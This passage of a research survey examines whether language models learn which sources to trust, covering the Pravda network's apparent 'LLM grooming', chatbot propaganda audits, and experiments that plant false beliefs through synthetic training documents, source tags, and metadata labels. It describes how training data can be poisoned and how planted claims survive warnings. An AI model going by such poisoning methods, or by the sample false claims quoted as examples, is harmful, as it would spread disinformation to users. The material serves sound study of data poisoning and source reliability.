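Curating the training text therefore has little effect once a search program chooses what the model reads. The program may fetch a page that the filter rejected, or one too recent for the filter to have checked. Restricting the search to a vetted database would prevent this, but that would not work for an assistant that has to answer questions on any subject.

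### The Pravda network

A dispute about Russian propaganda involves both training and search. The Pravda network is a group of more than 190 websites that publish pro-Russian stories in many languages. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a report on a multilingual language model, recounts that the French government agency VIGINUM exposed the network in February 2024. Later investigators counted more than 3.6 million articles from that year alone. Because few people read the sites, they concluded that the network apparently existed mainly to get into the training data of language models. The American Sunlight Project, a non-profit, called this "LLM grooming". At that rate, a filter that removed 99% of the articles would still let through 36,000 a year.

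In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread. infoDOCKET (2025) reported that the chatbots repeated the false story in 33.55% of answers, debunked it in 48.22% and gave no real answer in the rest. The one-third figure became famous, and many people took it as proof that the grooming had worked.

An audit from the following month, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found much less. Working from Manchester and Bern, the researchers put 13 prompts to four chatbots, repeating each prompt to allow for chance. Of 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim. The researchers criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts, for choosing obscure ones designed to get around the chatbots' safeguards, and for counting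 some answers as repeating a claim when they had flagged it as disinformation. Their own audit covers one day and one language, and they call it preliminary.

The researchers conclude that gaps in reliable coverage explain the citations better than grooming does. The citations came almost entirely from very specific prompts about details that only the Pravda sites had covered. A subject on which reliable sources have published little or nothing is called a data void, and a chatbot that searches for such a subject finds whatever else has been published.

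The two explanations overlap more than this suggests. Anyone who invents a story creates a subject that no reliable source has covered, and a network that publishes millions of articles can do this repeatedly. A link in an answer is also weak evidence of grooming in the original sense, because it shows what the search program fetched but very little about what the model learned in training.

Audits from 2026 are consistent with the idea that results depend largely on the questions chosen. The Global Disinformation Index (GDI) chose subjects with little or no mainstream coverage. In GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of 128 answers. The British think tank Demos tested five models on claims from a Russian outlet under EU sanctions. According to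 InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), about one in six of 3,000 answers supported or amplified the claims, while 52% rebutted them.

*Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, December 2026) reports that leading chatbots repeat and cite Kremlin propaganda much less often than earlier work suggests. This held for questions about stories the Kremlin was pushing, and even more for general questions about Ukraine. When the chatbots gave the Kremlin's view, they questioned it more than half the time. Greene and Shapiro think earlier audits overstated the problem mainly because they used too few questions and tested too few models.

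So NewsGuard's figure of one third is a poor estimate of how often ordinary users encounter propaganda, and the true rate is probably low. The high figures still matter, because someone who sees a strange rumour on social media and asks a chatbot whether it is true is asking the kind of narrow question on which chatbots do worst.

The evidence also suggests that search matters more here than training. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) examined 18,263 answers from four AI search assistants about Latvia's parliamentary election that year. In Russian, 34.6% of answers cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states, compared with 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. These differences are large for questions about a single election, although citing a source doesn't mean endorsing it. The share didn't rise as the vote approached, and the researchers attribute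 the differences between languages mainly to how the assistants retrieve their sources.

In response to the Pravda network, the developers of TildeOpen excluded web domains under EU sanctions, including the network's, from the model's training text. They believe nobody had done this for a language model before. Filtering by origin catches propaganda however well it is written, which a score for style cannot do. It misses the same story on an unlisted site, and it doesn't affect what a search program later fetches. GDI suggests a regularly updated list of sites that hostile states are known to run, so that models can avoid them when they answer. This could remove the worst pages from a data void, but the model would still have nothing reliable to read there.

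## Do models learn from training alone which sources are reliable?

TildeOpen's developers could exclude the Pravda sites only because investigators had already exposed them. A model that learned during training to discount unreliable sources would not need a list of them. Several small experiments show that models can learn something like this if each statement is marked with its source and the sources have a track record of being right or wrong. But when researchers trained a newer model on text containing false claims, the people and institutions cited in the text made little difference, and the model learned most of the claims even from documents labelled as false.

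### Learning to trust a random tag

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, fine-tuned Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion weights, on statements from made-up sources. They gave 4,000 famous people random strings as aliases. Each "definition" in the training data consisted of a source tag, an alias and a name, so "qwerty xyz Cleopatra" meant that, according to the source qwerty, xyz is Cleopatra. One random tag stood for a reliable source and another for an unreliable one. Because the tags meant nothing beforehand, any difference in how the model treated the two sources had to come from the two-stage fine-tuning.

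In the first stage, the model trained on definitions and on questions with answers, each in a separate document. For 1,000 people, the definition had the reliable tag and the answers matched it. If the definition said xyz was Cleopatra, the answer to "What did xyz do?" was "Queen". For another 1,000, the definition had the unreliable tag and the answers matched somebody else. For example, one definition might say abc was Socrates, while an answer said abc had lived in the UK. Accepting definitions with the reliable tag therefore helped the model predict the answers, and accepting those with the unreliable tag made its predictions worse.

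In the second stage, the model trained only on definitions, 320 with each tag, for people and aliases it had not seen before. The definitions under both tags were all correct, but this stage had no questions that could show that. If the model had ignored the tags, it would have done equally well on later questions about either group.

The model did better on the aliases that the reliable tag had introduced. Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe such differences as "small but significant". They averaged their results over 20 runs, each with new tags, new aliases and a new division of the people. When they asked directly for the name behind an alias, accuracy was lower overall, but the gap between reliable and unreliable aliases was wider. The model had learned to predict the text of both kinds of definition about equally well, so it hadn't failed to memorise the unreliable ones. It had internalised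 them less, meaning it was less likely to treat them as true when it answered questions.

The researchers call this implicit meta-learning. Meta-learning means learning how to learn. Other researchers have designed algorithms to produce it, but here ordinary training produced it without being designed to.

### When the tags work

Each tag in the main experiment was always right or always wrong, unlike real sources, so the researchers also varied the tags' accuracy. When each tag was right half the time, the model ignored the tags and judged definitions by whether they fitted the answers. As the reliable tag became more accurate and the unreliable one less accurate, the model favored the reliable tag more strongly. When the reliable tag was 95% accurate, the model was more inclined to accept a false definition with that tag than a true one with the unreliable tag, even though its training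 data included answers that showed which definition was true.

A model that has learned to rely on the council in this way trusts it too much. Suppose again that rain delayed the opening of Harnley's footbridge and the clerk had copied the planned date, 2 May, from the programme. The model might keep giving that date even after training on several accounts of the postponed ceremony.

The effect also depended on word order, and was clear only when the name came last in the definition. If the name came before the alias, the model learned little from either tag, which fits an earlier finding that models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A". If the tag came at the end, the effect disappeared on questions about names and was weaker on the others. These models predict each word from the words before it, so a source that appears after a claim can't influence how the model predicts the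 claim. This could be a problem with real text, since scholars put their sources in footnotes and reporters often put "officials said" at the end of the sentence.

Among Pythia models, the effect first became noticeable at 1 billion weights and was stronger in larger models. This is probably partly because the test requires background knowledge, such as the fact that Socrates didn't live in the UK. The researchers also found the effect in Llama 2 7B and the larger GPT-Neo models. They also count T5-3B, which has a different design, but its results were less clear. In some runs its accuracy fell during training, and in others the effect seems to have been absent.

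The effect doesn't depend on pretraining or language. A tiny model trained from scratch on number puzzles showed a weak form of it, and an image-recognition network learned to prefer one of two patterns printed above grids of handwritten digits.

### Why it might happen

Krasheninnikov and colleagues offer two explanations, which could both be true. The first concerns gradients, which are lists of the small changes to a model's weights that would make it predict a particular text better. If the changes that help the model predict a definition also help it answer questions about the same person, learning the definition also improves its answers. Stage one may have moved the weights to a point where this happened more often for definitions with the reliable tag.

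To test this, they compared the gradients of definitions with those of the matching questions for the stage-two people, before the model had trained on any of them. They used the cosine of the angle between the gradients (1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated). The gradients were better aligned for definitions with the reliable tag, as the explanation predicts. Measured by squared distance, however, they were no closer for the reliable tag, and possibly farther apart, perhaps because that tag's gradients were larger.

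It is less clear why training would align the gradients. One possible reason is that models usually learn from small batches of examples, which tends to favour weights where different batches produce similar gradients. If so, larger batches should weaken the effect. They did, and it nearly vanished when the model processed almost all the data at once. But large batches also made the model worse at everything else, so the researchers don't treat this as proof.

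The second explanation is selective retrieval. The model may store definitions from the two tags in slightly different places among its weights and learn to retrieve mainly from the place that holds the reliable ones. If it did this by retrieving an alias's tag when a question came up, the tag should be detectable in its internal activity at that moment. A simple classifier that the researchers trained to detect it did no better than guessing. The same kind of classifier succeeded when they put the alias before the tag in the definitions, so the method can detect such a trace when one exists.

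It seems that the tag affected how the model learned a definition, but that the model didn't use the tag when it answered. Wineburg's historian could leaf back, find that a suspicious detail came from a novel, and reject it. A model that learned this way might give the novel less weight from the start, but it probably couldn't identify a detail's source afterwards, or reassess the detail if the source's reputation changed.

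Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain one of their results. In stage two, they also included definitions with a third tag that the model had never seen. On questions about names, the model did better on aliases defined with the new tag than on those defined with the reliable tag. Even if stage one mostly taught the model to distrust the unreliable tag, that would not explain the gap, because the model should then have done equally well with the other two tags. When the researchers merged the two stages into one, the model did better with the reliable tag than with the new one.

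The difference between the two familiar tags is well established, but it doesn't show that text with the reliable tag influenced the model more than text with an unfamiliar tag would have. The word "trust" therefore slightly overstates what the model learned.

### Two newspapers that disagree

In those experiments only one source described each alias. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) invented 60 chatbots and had two sources, "TechNews" and "BusinessNews", give conflicting accounts of what each one did. For 40 of the chatbots, the training text also contained descriptions without a source, which matched one of the two newspapers. For the other 20, it contained only the conflicting accounts. They fine-tuned the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, on this text and asked it what those 20 chatbots did.

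| How often TechNews matched the unattributed descriptions | How often the model gave TechNews's version |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

In the third row, where TechNews was right 75% of the time, the model sided with it nearly every time rather than three times in four. This is the better policy when the model has no other evidence. Always following TechNews gives 75% correct answers, whereas following it three times in four and its rival otherwise gives only 62.5%. In the last row, the model leaned slightly towards TechNews, which TechNews's record didn't justify.

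In this test the model only had to recall a description. Berglund and colleagues also tested whether it would behave like the chatbot that the more reliable newspaper described, for example by replying in German, but their early results were inconclusive. This may have had little to do with source reliability, since in a related experiment without conflicting sources, the same GPT-3 model performed the right task only 17% of the time, even after training on 300 paraphrases of each description. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' test required somewhat more than recall, since the model had to infer that xyz was a queen from the statement that xyz was Cleopatra.

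*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) interprets both experiments as abduction, which means inferring whatever would explain the evidence. If one source's statements keep fitting the rest of the training text, the source's reliability would explain the fit.

### Trust as agreement with the majority

The rest of the training text may also be wrong. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, studied how models use agreement between texts when the texts aren't labeled true or false. They wrote conflicting biographies of 1,000 invented people and trained Llama 2 7B on them. Each biography gave a birth date, a birthplace, a university, a subject and an employer.

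In one experiment, researchers trained a model on biographies that began by naming an invented newspaper from group A or group B. The two groups gave different versions of people's lives. For some people, the researchers added biographies that named no source, some agreeing with A's version and some with B's. When the added biographies were evenly split, the model showed no preference between the groups. When most of them agreed with A, the model favoured A's version even for people who had no added biographies. With a nine-to-one split, this preference grew during training and levelled off after about ten passes through the data.

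The model could learn this even when the only clue was a newspaper's issue number: issues numbered below 1,000 agreed with the majority, and higher-numbered issues did not. Position mattered here too, as the model's internal representations did not separate the two groups when the newspaper's name came at the end of the biography.

Li and colleagues found that the model already had preferences of this sort from pretraining. Without any added biographies, it favoured facts written in newspaper style over conflicting facts in novel style 64% of the time, and over those in social media style 61% of the time. It favoured correctly spelled biographies over badly spelled ones 60% of the time. In the Pythia models, the preference for newspaper style over social media grew with model size. The researchers suggest that models learn to favour formal text because it agrees more often with the rest of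 the pretraining data. To test this, they added biographies that supported the novels. The preference for newspaper style disappeared when support was split evenly between the two styles, and reversed when support favoured the novels nine to one.

The experiment covers fine-tuning on invented people, so it can't prove how the preference arose in pretraining, but it offers a plausible account of how a model might judge unlabeled sources. Ahdritz and Kleiman point out that pretraining text comes without information about its origin, so models have to tell sources apart mainly by superficial features of style. They add that models rarely see several documents on the same subject together during training. Langlois and Seignobos trusted style least as evidence, and a propagandist can imitate a newspaper's style more easily than its record of accuracy.

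Judging sources by how well they agree with the majority also resembles the truth-discovery algorithms, and can fail for the same reason. If group B had been right about everything and the added biographies had all copied group A, the model would presumably have learned to prefer A. Krasheninnikov and colleagues raise a similar worry about their own result, because widespread conspiracy theories or common misunderstandings could make an unreliable source look consistent with everything else.

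### Famous names make no difference

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used a newer model to study how deeply a model can come to believe a false claim planted in it. For each of 24 false claims, they had a language model write about 40,000 documents set in a world where the claim was true, including news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. They mixed these with an equal number of ordinary web pages and fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on the mixture, one claim at a time. Some claims were plausible, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. The researchers call others egregious, such as that gravity weakens with the cube of distance.

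Fine-tuning usually succeeded in planting the false claims. The models used the claims in calculations and code. They mostly stuck to them even after being warned that they had just been fine-tuned on something false, and when a second model argued with them over four turns. The egregious claims were less robust. On most measures, the probability that the original model assigned to a false claim explained roughly 60% of the variation in how well the planting worked across the 24 claims. So the model's existing knowledge did count against a claim, as Bayes' rule requires.

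Who made the claim seems to have mattered very little. The researchers revised the finished documents into three versions. One cited well-known real people and institutions, another cited believable invented ones, and the third removed every affiliation and mark of credibility. All three produced about the same degree of belief.

A fourth version, which replaced technical language with everyday words, did lower belief on some tests. This might mean that the model treats expert language as a sign of authority. But the largest drop was on a test in which the model chooses between two detailed technical accounts, and training on documents in everyday language would prepare it poorly for that. The rewriting also made the documents more generic, so Slocum and colleagues don't draw a firm conclusion from the result.

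Consistency and directness mattered much more. In another comparison, the researchers started with poor documents that contradicted the planted story in places, were vague about the claim, and contained obvious signs of machine writing, such as an unfilled space for a name. Either removing the contradictions or stating the claim more directly raised the model's belief substantially, while making the documents more realistic raised it far less.

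### Warnings

The researchers then told the model that the documents were false. They began each one with a sentence explaining that it was synthetic and had been inserted into the training data to make models believe something untrue. In a stronger version, they also summarized the story and pointed out which parts were false. In another, they described the document in the first line as a fake from "Makebelievistan".

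None of these warnings made much difference except for the egregious claims. The model came to believe documents making the more plausible claims about as firmly as it would have without a warning. It could understand the warnings, though. When asked whether to trust a labelled document, it easily recognised that the document was false.

The original Llama model also rated many of the unlabelled documents as obviously machine-written, almost as obviously as the labelled ones, yet it still learned from them. After training, each model rated the documents about its own planted claim as more realistic than before and, for some of the plausible claims, as more realistic than ordinary web pages. So it may be too late to ask a model to check its sources after it has learned from them.

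An instruction to pretend prevented belief better than a warning did. The researchers trained a model on conversations that opened with the false story, a statement that it was false, and an instruction to act as if it were true. When they later removed this opening, the model stopped making the false claims. They suggest that training changed how the model plays a role without changing its ordinary answers. Putting the same instruction at the top of a document instead of a conversation helped, but didn't fully prevent the model from believing the story.

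Krasheninnikov and colleagues found something similar on a smaller scale. In one side experiment, they skipped stage one and replaced the two random tags with the words "is" and "is not". The model was more likely to give the name when the definition had used "is". But it did no better with "is" than with "is not" on questions about the person's life, such as which country they had lived in. Training on the statement that somebody is not Marie Curie apparently still led the model to associate that person with facts about her.

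These results are discouraging for a developer who hopes to keep doubtful documents in a corpus and simply mark them. A line at the top of the Donation of Constantine saying that it is a forgery might do little to stop a model learning that the emperor gave away half his empire. Adding Valla's treatise could do more, because it is a separate text that contradicts the Donation. Slocum and colleagues didn't test that. Apart from the warnings, all the text they added for each claim supported it, so any other contradiction could only have come from the ordinary web pages.

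### Errors that hang together

Krestnikov trained models on solutions to mathematical problems, half of them correct and half incorrect. The text named no sources, so any preference for the correct solutions had to come from the training itself. The models had a modest preference for them when the errors were random and none when the errors followed one consistent rule.

That preference is hard to measure, and Krestnikov had to correct his first attempt. The usual method compares the probability the model gives to the correct solution with the probability it gives to one wrong solution. Suppose a problem has one right answer and ten possible wrong ones, and the model has learned only that half of all solutions are wrong. It gives the right answer a probability of 0.5 and each wrong one 0.05. The right answer is then ten times as probable as any wrong one, even though the model has no preference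 for truth, because the other 0.5 is split among ten wrong answers.

The corrected measure adds up all the wrong solutions that the program generating the errors could have produced:

share = *P*(correct) / (*P*(correct) + total *P* of all possible wrong solutions)

A model that only reproduces the frequencies in its training text scores 50% on this measure, however many wrong answers there are. On the old measure, the largest model in the main experiments favoured the correct solution in 87.4% of cases, but the correct solution's share on the new measure was 59.0%. The smaller models had looked successful on the old measure, at 72% to 89%, but showed no preference for the correct solution on the new one.

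The difference is clearest in an experiment where Krestnikov varied the number of consistent false rules that the errors could follow.

| Number of false rules | Correct solution wins the comparison | Share of probability on the correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.0% | 47.9% |
| 2 | 79.1% | 47.8% |
| 3 | 83.1% | 41.8% |
| 5 | 86.1% | 41.9% |
| 10 | 90.1% | 38.7% |

Krestnikov has withdrawn the argument that models prefer whichever set of answers is simpler to describe. The main evidence for it in the first version of *Truth as a Compression Artifact* was the jump from 47% to 79%, which does not appear in the second column of figures. The argument would have been an attractive explanation of why models favor the truth, because the truth is one coherent system and errors usually aren't. Krestnikov has also withdrawn the claims that the preference appears at every model size and that consistent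 errors do worse than chance. The paper keeps its title, but compression is now only the idea that motivated it.

Whether the model can predict the error seems to matter more. In a later experiment with larger models, from 418 million to 3.08 billion weights, the correct solution's share was about 55% to 57% when errors were random. It fell to between 43% and 45% when the error depended on a single digit in the problem, so that a model could learn which mistake to expect. The models may have shifted towards the false answers or only become less sure of the right one, and Krestnikov's data can't distinguish between the two. In the models with 474 million weights, the correct solution still had 65% of the probability split between it and the particular wrong answer that the digit rule selected.

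The proportion of false solutions in the training data also mattered. When 60% of the solutions followed one consistent false rule, the model favoured the false solution in 72% of pairs, and when 80% did, it favoured the false solution in 90%. The pairwise comparison is fair here because the false rule gives only one wrong answer to each problem. The correct solution did better against random errors. With four different errors for every correct solution, the model gave the correct one 36% of the probability, compared with the 20% expected from frequency alone.

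The same thing happened when Krestnikov trained models on Wikipedia paragraphs and consistently replaced some names with others, so that every "France" became "Japan". The models showed no preference for the true version. He makes no claims about commercial models, which are far larger and train on far more varied text. A large model has also learned many facts that would contradict a false rule. But his results give no reason to expect that training alone will teach a model to favour the truth over a consistent falsehood.

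### Do the results conflict?

Slocum and colleagues take their finding about famous names as evidence that apparent credibility does not play a strong role, at least in their setting. They cite Krasheninnikov and colleagues as having suggested that it does. Both results can be right, because a tag and a famous name give a model different kinds of evidence.

The model in Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment could learn to trust the reliable tag because it had seen the tag a thousand times, always before a definition that helped it predict other text. An invented professor in one of the synthetic documents had no track record to learn from. A real university has a reputation, but anyone can mention it. If fake articles cite Stanford about as often as honest ones do, the likelihood ratio of a mention is close to 1, so even a careful reader wouldn't change their mind much. An article that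 Stanford itself published would be better evidence, but the model had no way to tell it from one that only mentioned Stanford.

The 40,000 synthetic documents about Roman concrete also never contradicted each other, whereas TechNews and BusinessNews did, which forced the model to prefer one of them. Even if the model had discounted each document slightly for lacking a credible author, that much repetition could have hidden the effect. Belief in the plausible claims usually appeared after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, so it would be useful to test whether famous names make a difference near that threshold, or when two sets of documents disagree.

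The results with warnings are harder to explain away, since the warnings plainly labeled the text as false. A warning, like a random tag, may affect learning only if it has previously helped the model predict something. Understanding a sentence and using it to decide how much to learn from the next one may be separate abilities, which would also fit the "is not" experiment. None of these studies tested this idea. Researchers could do so by first training a model on many documents with the warning, together with separate questions whose answers contradict those documents, and then checking whether the warning protects the model from new false claims.

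A recent experiment comes close to testing this, though with mostly false facts. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, fine-tuned a model with 8 billion weights on documents about thousands of these facts. Each document followed a tag containing a fact and treated that fact as true. They tested the model by putting new false facts inside the tag when asking it questions. It answered as if they were true, without mentioning the tag, 9% of the time before training, 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. The model was reading these facts rather than recalling them from training, and it gave them up under pressure more easily than the models that Slocum and colleagues had trained. Still, the tag gained influence because its contents had matched the text that followed, and it made no difference that most of the facts were false.

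Krestnikov's results are compatible with those of the tag experiments. Without information about sources, Krestnikov's models could not reject a consistent false rule. A tag can make that possible, but only if the statements under it agree with other text in the collection, and a false story can also meet that condition if enough writers repeat it. Training would have made Pythia rely on the liar's tag just as readily if the answers in stage one had been lies.

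For a model to learn in this way that the Harnley register is reliable, the training text would have to identify the council as the source of an entry before giving the date. Other documents would also have to confirm enough of the council's entries, preferably without having copied them. A local newspaper's reports of council business might do that. Ordinary pretraining text seldom identifies the source first.

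## Does labelling training documents with their source help?

Developers can put the source at the start of each training document, because the web crawls that supply most pretraining text also record each page's address. Several teams have trained models on text labelled this way, and the models usually learned somewhat faster. Other researchers have trained models to name the document that a fact came from. None of these studies tests whether a model learns to disbelieve false claims from a source that the labels identify as unreliable.

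### The method

*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) introduces a simple recipe called MeCo. Metadata is information about a document, such as its web address, topic or date.

1. For the first 90% of training, a program puts the site's address before each document, so a Wikipedia page begins with "URL: en.wikipedia.org".
2. The model reads the address, but the training program ignores it when calculating the loss, the measure of prediction error that training reduces. Only the document's own words count.
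3. For the last 10% of training, the model reads ordinary documents without addresses.

The model therefore learns what kind of text tends to follow an address, without having to predict the address. In early trials, including the address in the loss made the results slightly worse.

The unlabelled text at the end of training matters more, because people who use the model won't put a web address before every question. A model trained only on labelled text averaged 50.3 on ten standard tests, compared with 55.7 for a model trained in the ordinary way. A model trained on labelled text and then unlabelled text averaged 56.7.

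### Making room for useful facts

An earlier experiment suggested why a label might help. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how much knowledge a model can store by training models on biographies of invented people. They chose every fact at random, so they could calculate how much information the text contained. A birth date picked from 67,200 possibilities, for example, contains log₂(67,200), or about 16 bits. Models trained on each fact 1,000 times stored about 2 bits per weight, so one date took up the capacity of about eight weights. Models trained on each fact only 100 times stored about half as much.

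They then diluted the useful biographies with junk, which made up seven-eighths of the training tokens. The junk was biographies of 100 million other invented people, far too many for the model to memorise. Each useful fact still appeared 100 times, but the model stored only about a twentieth as much useful knowledge as before. More repetition reduced the damage, but even with 1,000 exposures to each useful fact, the model stored somewhat less useful knowledge than it had with 100 exposures and no junk.

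Adding a special token to the start of every useful biography restored much of the storage capacity that the model had lost to junk. With 100 exposures, the model stored half as much as it had without junk, compared with a twentieth when the token was absent. With 300 exposures, the loss disappeared. The model received no explanation of what the token meant. Allen-Zhu and Li compare the token to putting "wikipedia.org" before every Wikipedia paragraph, and suggest that a model could learn on its own which sites are rich in knowledge.

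However, the junk wasn't false. Both groups of biographies were randomly invented in the same style, and the junk didn't contradict the useful ones. The useful biographies differed only in that the same people kept reappearing. The token apparently signalled which facts would recur and were therefore worth storing, a standard that a site repeating one conspiracy theory every day would also meet.

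### Scrambled addresses

Gao and colleagues tested labels on real web pages. Their main model had 1.6 billion weights and trained on 160 billion tokens from the filtered DataComp-LM collection. It matched the average score of an ordinary model trained on 240 billion tokens, using a third less data. The method also improved models with 600 million to 8 billion weights and worked on two other collections.

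The improvement over an ordinary model trained on the same amount of text was only one point. That point represents such a large saving in text because a model at this stage needs much more text to gain another. Scores rose by 5.2 points on a set of elementary science questions but fell on three of the other tests. The researchers ran each experiment once, though they estimate that chance had little effect on the averages.

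They then replaced each site's address with a random string such as "7dsjuj3a-olp0". Pages from the same site still shared a label, but the label no longer identified the site. The average score was again 56.7.

This is informative because a model could in principle connect a readable address with what other pages say about the site, which would be a kind of lateral reading. Many web pages mention Wikipedia, for example, and some discuss how far to trust it. Scrambling the labels made that connection impossible but didn't worsen the results, at least on these tests. The labels therefore seem to help by showing which documents belong together, not by drawing on the site's reputation elsewhere. Archivists group records by creator for a similar reason, but they also describe the creator.

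A model that uses labels to group documents may also learn which groups to trust. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' source tags were random strings too, and their model still came to favour the tag with the better record. Gao and colleagues suggest that their own result may arise because the model learns to prioritise documents from useful groups, or because it organises what it learns better without learning which groups are useful.

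Another of their experiments makes the second explanation a little more plausible. They had a language model describe each document's topic in two or three words, such as "technology leader biography", and used this description as the label instead of the address. The average was 56.6, almost the same as before. A topic label would put Harnley's register and the travel blog in one group, since both are about the bridge. If grouping documents by topic works as well as grouping them by source, the gain on these tests probably has little to do with source reliability.

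### Ratings and topics

If models benefit from knowing which documents are good, a label that rates each document should help. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi compared several kinds of label in *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (May 2025). They trained models with 1.5 billion weights on the educational web pages of FineWeb-Edu. They left the label off a random tenth of the text throughout training, instead of saving the unlabelled text for the end.

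A model trained with full web addresses as labels needed 60 billion tokens to match the average score that ordinary training reached with 100 billion. Labelling documents with quality scores, or with topic and format, gave no speed-up. Adding a quality score to the address left the model slightly worse than one trained without labels.

Fan and colleagues also tried MeCo but failed to reproduce its gain. Their version averaged 46.7, the same as ordinary training. They suggest that the difference may come from the data, the models or the testing software. Both teams found that addresses help, but they got different results with MeCo.

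The quality scores in the May experiment could take only three values, because FineWeb-Edu had already dropped the pages with low scores. In November, *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) tested two-digit quality scores and free-form topic descriptions written by a language model. The new scores saved as much training as addresses did, and the topic descriptions saved about half as much. This overturns the earlier conclusion that only addresses speed up training.

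| Label before each document | Average on nine tests |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7 |
| Quality score, three levels | 46.6 |
| Quality score, two digits | 47.3 |
| Topic and format, 576 combinations | 46.7 |
| Topic and format, free description | 47.3 |
| Full address | 47.7 |
| Site name only | 47.2 |
| Rest of the address only | 46.9 |
| Five new tokens, the same on every document | 47.1 |

The site name, which identifies the publisher, produced half the gain from the full address by itself. The rest of the address, which often summarises the page (as "/wiki/Metadata" does), helped slightly. The two-digit rating did somewhat worse than the address, and combining the two brought no further benefit by the end of training. The rating also estimates how educational a page is rather than how accurate it is.

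The last row of the table is the most surprising, because five tokens that never change produced nearly half of the gain even though they carry no information about any particular document. Fan and colleagues found that the model used the tokens differently for documents of different quality, so it may have learned some of the grouping on its own. The differences in the table are all small, and the researchers say they still don't clearly understand why labels work.

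### When labels do harm

In the May experiments, address labels helped only when each test question came after five worked examples. The model with address labels then scored 47.8, compared with 46.7 for the ordinary model. Without the examples, the scores were 46.9 and 46.7.

A month earlier, in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) had found a more extreme version of this pattern using artificial languages. Each training sentence followed one of 32 grammars, produced by five choices, each between two sets of rules. Half of the sentences had a label recording some or all of those choices. After training, the model had to complete an unlabelled sentence grammatically, given its beginning.

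| Tokens the model saw first | No labels in training | Labels for three choices | Labels for all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 81.0% | 7.2% | 0.0% |
| 10 | 83.4% | 88.4% | 74.0% |
| 25 | 81.6% | 87.8% | 83.0% |
| 50 | 83.4% | 85.6% | 82.4% |

The explanation comes from elementary probability. When the label is missing, the model has to allow for every label that the text might have had:

*P*(continuation given the prompt) = sum over all labels of *P*(label given the prompt) × *P*(continuation given the prompt and label)

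Labels make the last factor easier to learn because they identify the grammar, but the model gets less practice at inferring the label from the text. This hardly matters with a long prompt, which makes the grammar obvious, but with a short one the model can't identify the grammar, so it fails. Five worked examples presumably help a model trained with address labels in the same way, by showing it what kind of text to produce.

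A short prompt such as "When did the Harnley footbridge open?" gives little hint of the kind of page that would answer it. Ordinary English pages have much more in common than these grammars do, so a fall from 81% to zero is very unlikely in practice. Higuchi and colleagues still advise developers not to use labels more detailed than a model could infer from a typical prompt.

### Citing a document from memory

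Labels may also help a model state where it learned something. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, tried to teach a small model to do this without retrieval. They wrote 100,000 documents containing facts about invented people and gave each document an identifier, such as "bro-goo-aus-joh", made from the surnames in it. They then took a model with 1.1 billion weights and trained it in two stages:

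1. The model continued its pretraining on all the documents, with the identifiers included in the text.
2. In instruction tuning, a form of fine-tuning on example requests and responses, it practised answering questions and adding the identifier of a supporting document. The questions covered only half of the documents.

The test questions were about the other half, so the model had to cite documents it had never practised citing. When it answered correctly, its first choice of identifier was right 47.3% of the time. A program stopped it from inventing identifiers, but it still had to choose among a very large number of real ones.

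This result depended on putting the identifier after every sentence. A single identifier at the beginning or end of the document worked poorly, probably because the model associated it with the document and not with the individual facts. But repeating the identifier made the training text about 80% longer and the model worse at predicting ordinary English. A compromise was to put the identifier once at the end and train the model to recite the rest of the document, from the answer onwards, before giving the identifier.

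Khalifa and colleagues also had to augment the training data by making extra copies of each document, with the sentences shuffled and the identifier unchanged. Without these copies, the model couldn't reliably connect the identifier with the facts. Copying individual facts into other documents improved the model's answers but not its citations. Augmentation makes training more expensive, so the researchers suggest limiting it to sources already known to be reliable. The model could then cite only sources its developers had decided to trust.

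The position of the label also matters. A source tag that came after the claim had little or no effect on what Krasheninnikov and colleagues' model learned to treat as true. For citation, though, the label seems to work best after the claim. A developer who wanted a model both to weigh a source and to cite it might have to put the label before and after the claim.

*Cite Pretrain* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) moved from invented biographies to real documents (Wikipedia articles, web pages and scientific papers), along with some newly written fictional documents that no model could have seen. Each document's title served as its identifier. Using a model with 7 billion weights, the study compared adding the title at the end of each passage with a more elaborate method called active indexing.

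In active indexing, a language model writes extra training text. Some of it is questions about the contents of a named document, which train the model being trained to go from source to fact. The rest is answers that combine several documents and cite each one, which train it to go from fact to source. The extra text had about seven times as many tokens as the original documents.

| Documents | No training on the documents | Title at the end | Active indexing |
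|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 20.0% | 24.1% | 30.9% |
| Web pages | 5.9% | 8.9% | 29.3% |
| Scientific papers | 0.6% | 2.4% | 32.6% |
| New fictional documents | 0.9% | 2.4% | 24.4% |

The figures give the share of citations that were correct. For Wikipedia and the web pages, a citation counted as correct if another model judged that the document supported the statement. For the other two groups, it had to be the document the question came from. The Wikipedia figures start high because Wikipedia titles are mostly names of things, so a model can often guess them. GPT-4.1, a much stronger model from OpenAI, did about as well on Wikipedia (23.0%) but got no citations right for the web pages or scientific papers.

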